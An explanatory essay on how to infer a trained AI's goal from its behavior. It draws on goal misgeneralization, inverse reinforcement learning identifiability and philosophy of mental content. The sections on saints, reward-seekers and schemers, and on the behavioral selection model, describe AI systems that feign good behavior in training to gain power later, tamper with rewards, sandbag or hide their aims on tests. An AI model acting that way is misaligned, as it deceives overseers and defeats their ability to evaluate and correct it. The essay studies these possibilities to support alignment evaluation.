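# Inferring an AI model's goal: the disjunction problem and rule-following skepticism

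## What it means to say that a trained network has a goal

Inferring an AI model's goal means working out which outcome its behavior is directed at, based on what the model has done and how it came to do it. Engineers rarely write a goal into a modern AI system. They train the system until it behaves well on many examples, and several quite different goals usually fit everything it did. Philosophers met similar problems earlier, when they asked what makes a thought be about one thing rather than another, and what makes a person's past behavior count as following one rule rather than another.

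In a simple computer game made of corridors, an agent (a program that observes a situation and picks an action) starts each corridor at the left-hand end, and a coin worth one point lies at the right-hand end. After thousands of corridors, the agent runs right every time, jumps any pits in the way, and takes the coin. It may want the coin, the right-hand end, or the point. The three have come together in every corridor so far, so nothing the agent has done favors one over the others. This example simplifies a real experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Agents trained on a video game with the coin always at the right-hand end generally ignored the coin once it lay elsewhere.

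The agent's behavior comes from a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the picture on the screen as numbers, multiplies and adds them through successive layers, and outputs numbers that determine the next action. At first the weights are random, and the agent moves aimlessly. During training, the agent plays the game and receives a numerical score called reward, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. This happens millions of times, and no one ever writes "get the coin" into the network.

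The training record is the finite set of situations, actions and feedback through which the network was trained. The policy is much bigger, because it maps every input the network could receive to what the network would do. Distribution shift occurs when the network faces situations that differ from those in its training, such as a corridor with the coin in the middle.

A goal, finally, is an outcome that a system's behavior is directed at, so that missing it counts as failure by the system's own standard. The last few words matter. If the agent runs past a coin, the people who built the game will call that a failure. But if the agent's goal was the right-hand end, it has not failed at anything. ("Wants" is shorthand for having a goal in this sense. It implies nothing about feelings.)

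### From record to policy, and from policy to goal

Getting from the training record to a goal takes two inferences, which can go wrong separately.

Inferring a policy from the record means inferring what the network would do in every situation from what it did in training. Suppose the network has only two possible actions and there are 100 situations it has never met. Then 2^100 policies, about 10^30, match the record perfectly but differ from one another in at least one of the new situations. Learning algorithms favor some of these policies over others, but the record alone does not rule any of them out.

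Even someone who knows an agent's whole policy still has to infer its goal. Suppose that in bright corridors the agent goes to the coin wherever it lies, and in dark corridors it runs straight past. It could be described as wanting coins and sometimes failing to see them, or as wanting brightly lit coins and never failing. Both descriptions match the policy on every input, so watching more behavior cannot separate them. Any behavior also maximizes something. If the sequence of actions the agent takes is assigned the value 1 and every other sequence 0, the agent is a perfect maximizer. Finding that a goal fits the policy therefore means very little unless there is some further reason to prefer that goal to its rivals.

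Uncertainty about a network's goal could be underdetermination or indeterminacy. Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several answers, though one of them may be true. Indeterminacy means that no fact makes one answer true and the others false. A number in a sealed envelope is underdetermined. The number of hairs a man must lose before he is bald is plausibly indeterminate, since counting hairs would not settle it.

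The step from record to policy looks like ordinary underdetermination. Once training stops, the weights are fixed, so what the network would compute for any given screen is definite, and anyone can find it by feeding the screen in. There are just too many screens to check them all. It is less clear whether the step from policy to goal is the same kind of problem. Something inside the network may make it true that it wants coins but sees them poorly. Or "wants coins" and "wants bright coins" may be two descriptions of the same machine, with no further fact to decide between them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) leans toward the second view. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioral measures depend on how the researcher has formalized goals and agents, and probes of a network's internal states depend on what those states mean.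 But something nobody can measure might still exist. To conclude that the goal is indeterminate, one would also have to assume that there is nothing more to a goal than what some measure could detect.

An investigator should run another test if the network's goal is underdetermined, meaning that the network has a definite goal but the evidence doesn't yet identify it. If the goal is indeterminate, there is no fact about which single goal the network has, so another test can't find one and naming one in a report would be an overstatement.

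Two philosophical problems make these steps harder than they look. The first is the disjunction problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to Jerry Fodor in 1984. It arises for any theory on which a mental state means whatever causes it. If dogs cause a certain state, and a fox in poor light occasionally does too, the theory has to explain why the state means "dog" and is wrong about the fox, rather than meaning "dog or fox" and being right both times.

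Rule-following skepticism is Saul Kripke's argument, drawn from Wittgenstein, that no fact about a speaker settles which rule the speaker has been following, since rules that differ on new cases can fit every past case. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply this argument to language models, with the finite training data in place of the speaker's history.

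### Saints, reward-seekers and schemers

A corridor agent's goal doesn't matter much, but a system's goal matters more when the system is capable enough to understand that it is in training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success at a task becomes a weaker sign of alignment (roughly, having the goals the designers intended) as systems grow more capable, because a system with other goals may behave well for as long as good behavior is useful to it.

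The usual labels for the possibilities come from a story in Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child designs. Some candidates are Saints, who want to look after the child's interests. Sycophants will do whatever pleases the child in the short term. Schemers have their own plans for the money and will say anything to get the job. The child sees only how the candidates behave, and all three kinds can behave well for the length of a trial.

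*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) adopted the term "schemer" and tightened the definitions. A training saint pursues what training rewards. A reward-on-the-episode seeker (here, a reward-seeker) aims at the reward process itself, such as the grader's mark or the number in the database, over the episode, the period in which training pushes the model to do well. A schemer pursues the same reward, but as a means of getting power later for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith cautions that training with reward does not automatically produce a reward-seeker. Reward changes the weights, but this leaves open what the resulting network aims at.

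If the corridor agent became clever enough to understand its training, it could be a saint, a reward-seeker or a schemer. A saint goes on taking coins in every new corridor. A reward-seeker takes coins while doing so is rewarded, but if it can change the score directly, it will do that instead. A schemer takes coins for as long as missing one would lead its trainers to modify it, and stops when they no longer can. The three may leave identical training records. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent if fairly standard methods were used to train a goal-directed model that is aware of its own situation and somewhat more capable than humans. By scheming he meant that the model performs well in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power. This was explicitly a gut estimate, and it covers only models that already have goals.

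The agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand end fits none of the three labels. It belongs to a fourth class, which Carlsmith calls the "misgeneralized non-training-gamer". Carlsmith's example is a model rewarded for getting gold coins in a world where coins were the only gold things. It learns the goal of getting gold things in general, and later heads for a gold cupcake. Such a model has the wrong goal but is generally easier to catch than a schemer, because it is not trying to manipulate the tests.

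### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a general explanation of why training would fail to distinguish between these models. It starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the behavior it produces causes training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will gain the most influence, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. In the graph for an agent that writes code, roughly, actions lead to passed test cases and a good score from an automatic grader, which together produce reward. Reward gives the pattern influence over what the AI does after it is deployed, and that influence has further consequences, such as long-term power.

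One can then place any goal on the graph and ask how much the pursuit of it raises the pattern's own influence. Three families of goals reach the maximum:

- Fitness-seekers aim at the influence itself, or at a close cause of it. Reward-seekers belong here.
- Schemers aim at some consequence of having influence, so they need the influence first.
- "Kludges" aim at a patchwork of things further back on the graph, passing tests in one place and pleasing the grader in another, in a mix that happens to bring in full reward.

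On this graph, behavior in training cannot break the tie. Only what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors can do that. Examples are a bias toward simple goals or toward habits left from earlier training.

The saint is missing from the list because of flaws in the reward. If a test case contains a mistake, a model that wants to write correct code will fail the test, while all three families above will get the reward. In the corridors, where every coin earns reward and nothing else does, the saint would do as well as any other model. Training could still produce a saint even with a flawed reward, because Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect real training to push models all the way to the maximum reward.

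The exact three-way tie is partly a product of the simple graph, as they acknowledge. Developers test models before release, and a strict reward-seeker will do something harmful if they openly offer it high reward, so they may decide not to deploy it. A schemer may give up some reward to pursue other routes to power. These corrections change how fit each family is, but good performance in training is still not a reliable guide to the goal behind it.

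A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), shows that even "reward-seeker" covers several goals. In reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, the algorithm strengthens an action taken at time t according to its return:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r is the reward at each moment, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. An agent might care only about the return on its present action and be indifferent to the episode as a whole. In the corridor, the only reward is one point at the end, so with γ = 1 the return on every action is also one point. This equals the reward for the episode, so the two agents behave identically. Their behavior might later diverge. An agent concerned only with the return on its present action would find it much harder to take part in a long plot against its overseers, and so may be safer. The same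 essay describes a third related agent, which wants to remain in use and will sacrifice reward to do so.

### When there may be no single goal

All of this assumes that the network has a goal. Cotra noted that people who are optimistic about AI risk often expect models to act largely out of habit, and find the talk of saints and schemers too human. A policy made of context-bound habits, with no single goal behind them, is called a heuristic policy. The corridor agent could easily have one, with a habit of running right where there is floor to the right and a habit of jumping where there is a pit. Those two habits produce a perfect training record, and when the coin moves to the middle of the corridor, the agent looks as if it wants the right-hand end. But if the only way to that end is a short detour to the left, the agent will run into the wall and keep running. It is hard to say what the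 agent has failed at by its own standard, because neither habit includes an outcome to achieve.

People are partly like this. Carlsmith's examples are someone who walks past a cookie jar and reaches in before deciding to, and a trader whose instincts work for bonds but would fail for cryptocurrency. Carlsmith calls this "messy" goal-directedness and thinks it quite likely in AIs. But Carlsmith also expects any AI that copes with unfamiliar tasks to have some general ability to reason from ends to means. On that view, the labels apply to a degree, which may vary from one part of a model's behavior to another.

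It is an open question how far training favors habits. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a model with only a patchwork of habits does badly in new training environments where none of them apply, so training there will strengthen more general motivations. They also point out that developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case one motivation for each would be enough. They mention a model from Anthropic researchers that cares about cheating its scoring in coding tasks and behaves well in conversation. It is not obvious what to call this model, because "reward-seeker" fits it only in coding tasks and "saint" fits it only in conversation.

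*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a "motivation" very broadly, as anything that votes for actions it believes will lead to some result. The result can be as small as a closing bracket after an opening one. This definition lets one framework cover both planners and bundles of habits. But as Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge, having motivations in this sense does not show that a model has a goal in the stricter sense.

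Langosco and colleagues needed a stricter line. They were defining goal misgeneralization, in which a network keeps its skills under distribution shift but uses them for a goal its trainers did not intend, and that requires telling a network with the wrong goal from one with no goal. They compare two probabilities for an observed path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

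p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a fixed way of responding to inputs that doesn't optimize for anything. Each η is a prior, the weight given to a goal or a device before observing the behavior. The network counts as goal-directed if the first probability is larger on average. This definition is precise, but the answer can depend on the priors. Given the same path, someone who gives "always run right" a high weight among devices may class the corridor agent as a device, while someone who gives more weight to the goal of reaching the right-hand end may class it as an agent. The complaint in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* seems to apply here, because part of the answer that was supposed to come from the behavior comes from the formalization instead.

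For models with mixed motives, Carlsmith suggests asking the less metaphysical question of whether a model is enough of a schemer to be dangerous in the ways that schemers are. For example, would it hide its aims on a test or deliberately underperform? The question also applies to a bundle of habits and does not require a single label, but the answer still depends on what the model would do in situations it has not yet encountered.

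## Listing the goals that fit the training record

The search for the corridor agent's goal can start with a list of candidate goals, meaning all the goals that fit what it did in training. The obvious candidates are the features that always accompanied the coin: the right-hand end of the corridor, the wall behind the coin, the last stretch of floor and a round yellow shape. The agent may have any of these as its goal instead of the coin. Noticing them is the hard part, because people who designed a game about coins tend to focus on the coin.

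Joining candidates with "or" gives more goals that fit the record. An agent whose goal is the coin or the right-hand end succeeds when it reaches either, and in training it always reached both. The coin, the right-hand end and the point yield seven goals: each alone, the three pairs, and all three together. Fodor's disjunction problem concerns the same pattern in the meanings of mental states. Goals joined with "or" are easy to mistake for simpler ones. The agent may take a coin in the middle of the corridor and stop, as if its goal were the coin alone, but it may also leave a coin that is far out of the way and run to the right-hand end.

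A goal can also have a hidden condition, such as reaching the coin until 1 January 2030 and the left-hand wall after that. The list of candidates is endless, because the switch could come on any date after training ends and the later goal could be anything. Kripke's "quus", an operation that agrees with addition on every sum worked so far, has the same form. The condition can also be anything else that held throughout training. For example, an agent that pursues the coin only while its trainers can still modify it behaves like a schemer.

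Finally, the goal of getting reward also fits the training record, because the reward went up whenever the agent took the coin.

Some candidate goals can be ruled out because they depend on information the network never receives. For example, if the corridor agent's screen shows no clock, the agent cannot turn to the left-hand wall on a given day. A language model can often work out the date, for instance from news in a document, so this candidate stays on the list for such a model.

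### Counting the policies that remain

A small example shows how many policies can fit one training record. Suppose five yes/no features describe a corridor: whether the coin is at the right-hand end, whether the light is on, and whether there is a pit, a ladder or a low ceiling. That makes 2^5 = 32 situations, and in each the agent takes one of two actions. Training covered 8 of the 16 situations with the coin at the right-hand end and none of the other 16. In each of the 24 situations that training didn't cover, either action is consistent with the record, so 2^24 = 16,777,216 policies fit it.

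Watching the agent in one new situation halves this number, because half of the remaining policies specify the other action. After ten observations 16,384 policies remain, and after 24 only one remains.

The halving requires observations of all 24 situations that training left out, so the investigator has to observe every answer rather than infer any of them. With 30 features instead of five, there would be more than a billion situations to observe.

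Assumptions can make it much quicker to find the right policy. If the agent's action depends on at most one of the five features, only 12 policies are possible: two that ignore every feature, and two for each feature. Four well-chosen observations are then enough to identify the right one, even without a training record. But this reduction comes entirely from the assumption, which a record of eight situations cannot establish.

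### Many reward functions for one policy

Suppose the investigator has somehow made all the observations and knows the whole policy. Inferring a goal from that policy is the subject of a field called inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with the policy, or samples of it, and looking for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to what happens) that would explain it. Here "reward" means the investigator's description of what the agent is after, not the score that the trainers gave it.

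Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition, a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, and γ is again the discount factor, the weight on later rewards. P_π and P_a give the probabilities of each next state under the policy's action and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows π. So the condition requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

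If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for every policy. Every policy is then optimal, so no behavior can rule this reward out. The inequalities are also linear in R, so any weighted average of two rewards that fit the policy also fits. For example, if a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end both fit, so does a mix of 70 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second.

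Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Their rule of thumb was to choose, from the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The rule returns an answer and avoids the zero reward, but it gives no reason to think that the agent has the reward it returns.

A reward for doing exactly what the agent does is at the opposite extreme from the zero reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention it as a pathological case in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They also explain why finding some reward that fits is not enough, using a point that economists know from Robert Lucas. People change their behavior when their circumstances change, so a forecaster needs to know what they actually want. The same applies to predicting a network's behavior after deployment.

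### Potential shaping

The zero reward is easy to dismiss. A more troublesome family of alternatives comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Assign to each state any number Φ, called its potential, with Φ = 0 wherever the episode ends. Then change the reward for each step as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

This is potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. For example, suppose a corridor has three places, where A is the start, B is the middle, and C is the coin, where the episode ends. Entering C gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the potential is Φ(B) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere.

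| | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Step from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Step from B to C | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Return from A | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |

R′ looks bizarre as a description of what the agent wants, because it rewards getting to the middle of the corridor and penalizes taking the coin. Yet even if the agent can stop at B, taking the coin is still better. Each step of waiting at B earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and waiting forever adds up to −5, while taking the coin earns −4. Under R, the coin is worth 1 from B and waiting is worth 0, so the coin beats waiting by exactly 1 in both cases.

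The same thing happens on any path. Shaping adds an amount when the agent enters a state and subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. That remainder doesn't depend on what the agent does next.

As long as the discount factor stays at 0.9, R and R′ rank all the agent's options in the same way, so they can fairly be called one goal written in two ways. Suppose the discount factor drops to 0.5, which makes the agent more impatient, while each step keeps the reward it has under R or R′. Under R′, waiting at B forever now gives a total discounted reward of −1, while taking the coin still gives −4, so the agent waits. Under R, it still takes the coin. Nothing the agent did at 0.9 could have revealed this difference between the two reward functions.

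Cao and colleagues show exactly how much freedom is left. They study agents that take better actions more often but take every action sometimes, with a number λ setting how random the choices are. For such an agent, pick any long-run value v(s) for each state s. There is then exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

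The last two terms are potential shaping again, with Φ = −v. In the example with 32 situations and two actions, a reward function of this kind consists of 64 numbers. The policy has 32 independent probabilities, one per situation, so 32 numbers remain free.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the sets of rewards that fit different kinds of behavior, assuming unlimited data. Perfectly optimal behavior fits a larger set of rewards than noisy behavior does, because it shows only which action is best. How often a noisy agent takes the second-best action also shows how much worse that action is.

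*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this limit for very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. With one fixed environment, the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in cases the agent has no chance of visiting. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the limit is a property of the model, so a better estimator cannot remove it.

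Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits leads to the same result in the intended use. Any of the shaped rewards will work for reproducing good behavior in the same corridors, but the choice among them may matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what the agent will do elsewhere.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

All these results assume that the agent is at least fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) fits the behavior if p(R) = π, where π is the observed policy.

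Any reward function at all can then fit any policy. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. For the corridor agent, at least three kinds of pair fit equally well:

- A rational planner with R. The agent wants the coin and chooses the best way to get it.
- An anti-rational planner with −R. The agent hates the coin and always chooses the worst action by its own lights, which is to take the coin.
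- An indifferent planner. The agent runs right and jumps pits whatever its reward function is, and that function may as well be zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann define the anti-rational planner −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). When −p is given −R, the two minus signs cancel, and −p(−R) = p(R) = π. This holds in every environment, which makes the problem worse than potential shaping. However many new corridors the investigator builds, a coin-lover who plans well and a coin-hater who plans as badly as possible will do the same thing in all of them.

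A mistake here could be serious, because someone who tries to serve an agent's preferences but infers their opposite will do the opposite of what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann were considering a machine that infers human preferences, but their proof does not depend on whose policy is observed.

The definition of a goal used here arguably excludes the perfect coin-hater, since it is a stretch to say that an agent that collects every coin is directing its behavior at avoiding them. But the definition doesn't resolve less extreme cases. The agent that takes coins only in bright corridors still fits two sensible pairs: a desire for coins with a planner that sees poorly in dim light, and a desire for brightly lit coins with a planner that works properly.

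Choosing between such pairs requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about rewards or planners that cannot come from observing behavior. They argue that a general preference for simple explanations is not enough. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree, but it is less clear that the same assumptions carry over to a neural network. However, the proof uses only behavior, and a network's planner can be inspected in a way that a person's cannot.

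### What several environments can settle

If we assume the agent is a planner, we can identify its reward almost completely by watching it in several environments. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is slightly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Both explanations fit the agent's behavior in the original maze. The experimenter then moves the walls and finds that the agent goes to y instead if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four. This shows that y is rewarding and tells the experimenter something about how its reward compares with that of x.

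They turn this idea into a procedure for an experimenter who can build any environment out of a fixed set of states. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent in each pair choose between staying where it is and moving to the other state. Each round halves the number of states that could be the best. With 1,024 states, ten rounds find the best state, and another ten find the worst. The experimenter then gives the agent a choice in every remaining state at once between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds to find the point where the agent switches between the two options, which gives the value of each state on a scale from worst to best. Each round halves the error, so seven rounds bring it below one percent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number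 of states and ε is the error allowed.

Two kinds of ambiguity remain. First, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying all of them by a positive number changes only the units, which is harmless. Second, a reward of zero everywhere still fits any behavior, so the experimenter has to assume that the agent cares about something.

Few experimenters can build any environment they like, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only move the walls of a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze was wrong by more than 5 about the value of at least one square. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as possible was effective at identifying the reward.

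Cao and colleagues need only two environments, or two discount factors in the same environment. For their slightly random agents, a second policy gives a second set of equations. If the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states, the equations either determine the reward up to a constant or show that no single reward explains both policies. If no single reward does, the agent is not planning in the assumed way, or it wants different things in the two environments, as a bundle of habits might seem to. Cao and colleagues also warn that the equations may be badly conditioned, in which case small errors in measuring the policies produce large errors in the reward.

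These positive results rest on strong assumptions:

- Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, including ones it has never seen. Cao and colleagues allow randomness, but only of one particular form and of a known amount.
- The agent has the same reward function everywhere.
- The experimenter knows the discount factor and how each environment works.
- The experimenter has the right list of states. A goal that depends on the date, or on whether anyone is watching, cannot even appear among the answers unless the states record those facts.

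A trained network is most likely to violate the first of these assumptions, that the agent behaves optimally. The corridor agent may plan well in familiar corridors and badly in unfamiliar ones, and the method relies on its behavior in unfamiliar ones. If the agent runs past a coin there, a procedure that assumes optimal behavior has to infer that it did not want the coin much, even though it may have failed to recognize the coin.

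The form of the reward function matters as well. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, and Cao and colleagues attach them to a state and an action. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state too, and they get a much bleaker result. Suppose that stepping right from B always led to C in training. A reward function of this kind also assigns a number to stepping right from B and slipping back to A. That never happened in training, so the number didn't affect the agent's behavior. If the floor in the new environment is slippery, the number does matter, and the investigator doesn't know what it is. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the two environments differ in how actions work, a reward inferred from the first can imply anything about the second.

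Some methods infer less than the exact reward. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that an inferred reward can carry over to new environments without being fully identified if the observed environments' transition tables are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted mixture of the others. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) covers players who respond to one another, where the aim is only to find a reward that would make a player respond roughly as the true reward would. Even this can be impossible if the investigator has seen only one fixed pair of policies.

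### Inferring the rewards of language models

Researchers have recently begun to use inverse reinforcement learning on language models, treating the model's answers as the behavior to explain. Because more than one reward function can fit the same answers, *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. Its method narrows the distribution over successive rounds of evidence and flags unusual prompts where the inferred objective shouldn't be trusted. The paper tested this on a model that had been trained to be less toxic. Training with the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as the original training did.

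*Learning from Failures* (2025) gives extra weight to pairs of answers that a reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence, and finds that this shrinks the set of rewards that fit. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the objective that a model learned from human feedback and searches the reconstruction for features that correspond to gaming the reward.

The set of fitting rewards can shrink in practice, which is encouraging. But a reward function that reproduces the effects of training may describe what training encouraged rather than the model's goal, since a saint, a reward-seeker and a schemer could all have given the answers it was inferred from. A probability distribution can also narrow only among the rewards it includes. If those rewards depend only on the prompt and the answer, they don't include "be polite while someone is checking" unless the prompt gives some sign of whether anyone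 is checking. The distribution could then assign a high probability to "be polite" even though the alternative was never included.

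## Asking which goal the training selected for

On one view, a network's goal is whatever its training selected it to achieve. If that is right, the training history can settle which goal a network has when its behavior fits more than one. In the corridors, for example, the game's program gave the point for touching the coin, and being at the right-hand end earned nothing by itself.

A network's history already seems to matter to what its output means. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine SmartCredit, a network that turns a mass of personal data into a number that a bank treats as a credit score. Nothing in the network's layout makes the number about credit. With different training examples, the same starting network could have become a program for judging political affiliation.

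Philosophers of mind have worked out the idea in the most detail, as an answer to the disjunction problem.

### How error disappears and how functions restore it

Fodor explained the problem using what he called the crude causal theory, under which a mental state represents cats if and only if a cat causes it every time it occurs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a small fox puts Joan in the state that cats usually cause in her. On the crude theory, her state then means "cat or small fox" at best, so she is not mistaken. Any other apparent mistake would widen the meaning in the same way, so she can never be wrong.

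A crude theory of goals would have a similar problem. If an agent's goal were whatever its behavior leads to, an agent that usually reached the coin but sometimes fell into a pit would have the goal "coin or pit", and it would never fail to achieve its goal.

Fodor's own remedy, asymmetric dependence, is that foxes can cause the state only because cats can, and not the reverse. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that use functions instead. They hold that a state's content, or what it is about, depends on what selection favored the state or its mechanism for doing. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Ancestral hearts helped animals survive by pumping, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, if the function of Joan's state is to respond to cats, it can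 respond to a fox and be wrong.

Something can have a function even if it rarely performs it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, supposes that vervet monkeys give their eagle alarm mostly at clouds and airplanes. The alarm still means "eagle", because looking up benefits the monkeys only when there is a real eagle.

Functions seem to be what a theory of goals needs, because they supply a standard by which the system itself can fail. Suppose training kept the corridor agent's weights because they led to coins. If the agent later runs past a coin in the middle of the corridor, it has failed by its own standard, and it is a coin-seeker that copes badly with new corridors. The behavior alone would suggest that the agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end and that it is succeeding.

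### Three ways a function can be unclear

To use this approach, one has to know what selection favored a mechanism for, and there are several ways for that to be unclear.

One difficulty is choosing between near and distant causes. Fred Dretske's example is a kind of ocean bacterium that lives without oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it pull it toward magnetic north, which takes it down into sediment with little oxygen. An experimenter who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead it upward to its death. The magnets have made an error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free surroundings, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favored them for indicating oxygen-free surroundings by indicating the field's direction, so either description seems fair. For the corridor agent, the near cause is a patch of yellow on the screen and the distant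 one is the coin.

Another difficulty arises when two properties always occur together. A frog snaps its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Fodor supposes, for the sake of argument, that all flies and only flies in the frog's surroundings fit that description. Snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things then bring the same benefits. Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that if flies and small black things are the same objects, any process that selects a fly-catcher also selects a catcher of small black things. But "selected for catching flies" and "selected for catching black things" are different claims, and the process doesn't support one over the other. The coin and the right-hand end are related in the same way.

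*Darwin and Disjunction* replies that a trait counts as a solution to a problem of survival only under some descriptions, and that foraging theory, which studies how animals find food, needs those descriptions to state its generalizations. This gives biologists a good reason to prefer "food" to "small dark thing", but it is less clear that their preference reflects a fact about what the frog represents.

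The remaining difficulty is that selection can favor a trait for several effects in a single causal chain. Suppose a new form of hemoglobin spread among antelopes because it took up more oxygen, which let them graze on higher ground, where richer pasture improved their health and their chances of breeding. Selection favored the hemoglobin for all of these effects. The frog's signal led to a similar chain of effects, from catching the fly to digesting it to leaving offspring. This problem would remain even if some small dark moving things were not food.

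In the corridor, the agent touches the coin, which adds a point. The point becomes reward, and the reward strengthens the weights. A saint aims at the coin, a reward-seeker aims at the reward, and another kind of fitness-seeker aims at the strengthening of the weights. Training favored the agent's behavior for all of these effects, so "whatever training selected for" does not yet identify which one is the agent's goal.

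### What the action needed, or what the detector responded to

Ruth Millikan starts from the part of the system that uses a signal, which she calls the consumer. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal, and the machinery that shoots out the tongue consumes it. Millikan looks at past occasions when the consumer did what selection favored it for, and asks what the signal had to correspond to for that success. Ancestral frogs fed themselves when there was food where the tongue went, so the signal means "frog food here" rather than "reflected light here", since the light itself didn't feed them.

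We can treat the early layers of the corridor agent's network as the producer and the layers that choose the action as the consumer. Past runs to the right earned a point because the coin was there. So on Millikan's theory, the signal that makes the agent run means "coin that way", or more strictly "something worth a point that way", much as the frog's signal means food rather than fly. This suggests that the agent's goal is the coin or the point, rather than the right-hand end.

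Paul Pietroski shows what is odd about this with a story about the kimu, simple creatures that predators called snorf hunt at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that red things cause, and they like being in it. Each morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to take them away from the snorf, so the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the inner state means that there are no snorf that way. But if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, these kimu will eagerly head toward it. Pietroski concludes that they represent red and have no thoughts about snorf.

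The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained resemble the kimu. Training kept their behavior because it led them to coins, but they generally ignore a coin that has been moved. A follower of Millikan would say that these agents aim at coins and fail to reach them. This may correctly explain why they have the habit, but it predicts poorly where they will run next.

Papineau defends the Millikan-style reading for very simple creatures. If the kimu's state does nothing except keep them away from snorf, he sees nothing wrong with saying it represents safety. If the same visual system also guided them to apples and away from blood, its states would have to suit all those purposes, and one of those states might well mean "red". By that reasoning, the verdict on the corridor agent depends on how many different jobs its image-processing layers do, and they do few in a game with one task.

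Karen Neander instead bases content on the system that produces the state. On her theory, a sensory state represents what that system was selected to respond to, and a system can respond only to things that make a causal difference to it. A frog's visual system is not sensitive to whether an object is nutritious or is a fly, so the frog's state means "something small, dark and moving", and the kimu's state likewise means "red". Neander argues that the frog's state represents the object rather than the light reaching its eye, because the eye responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

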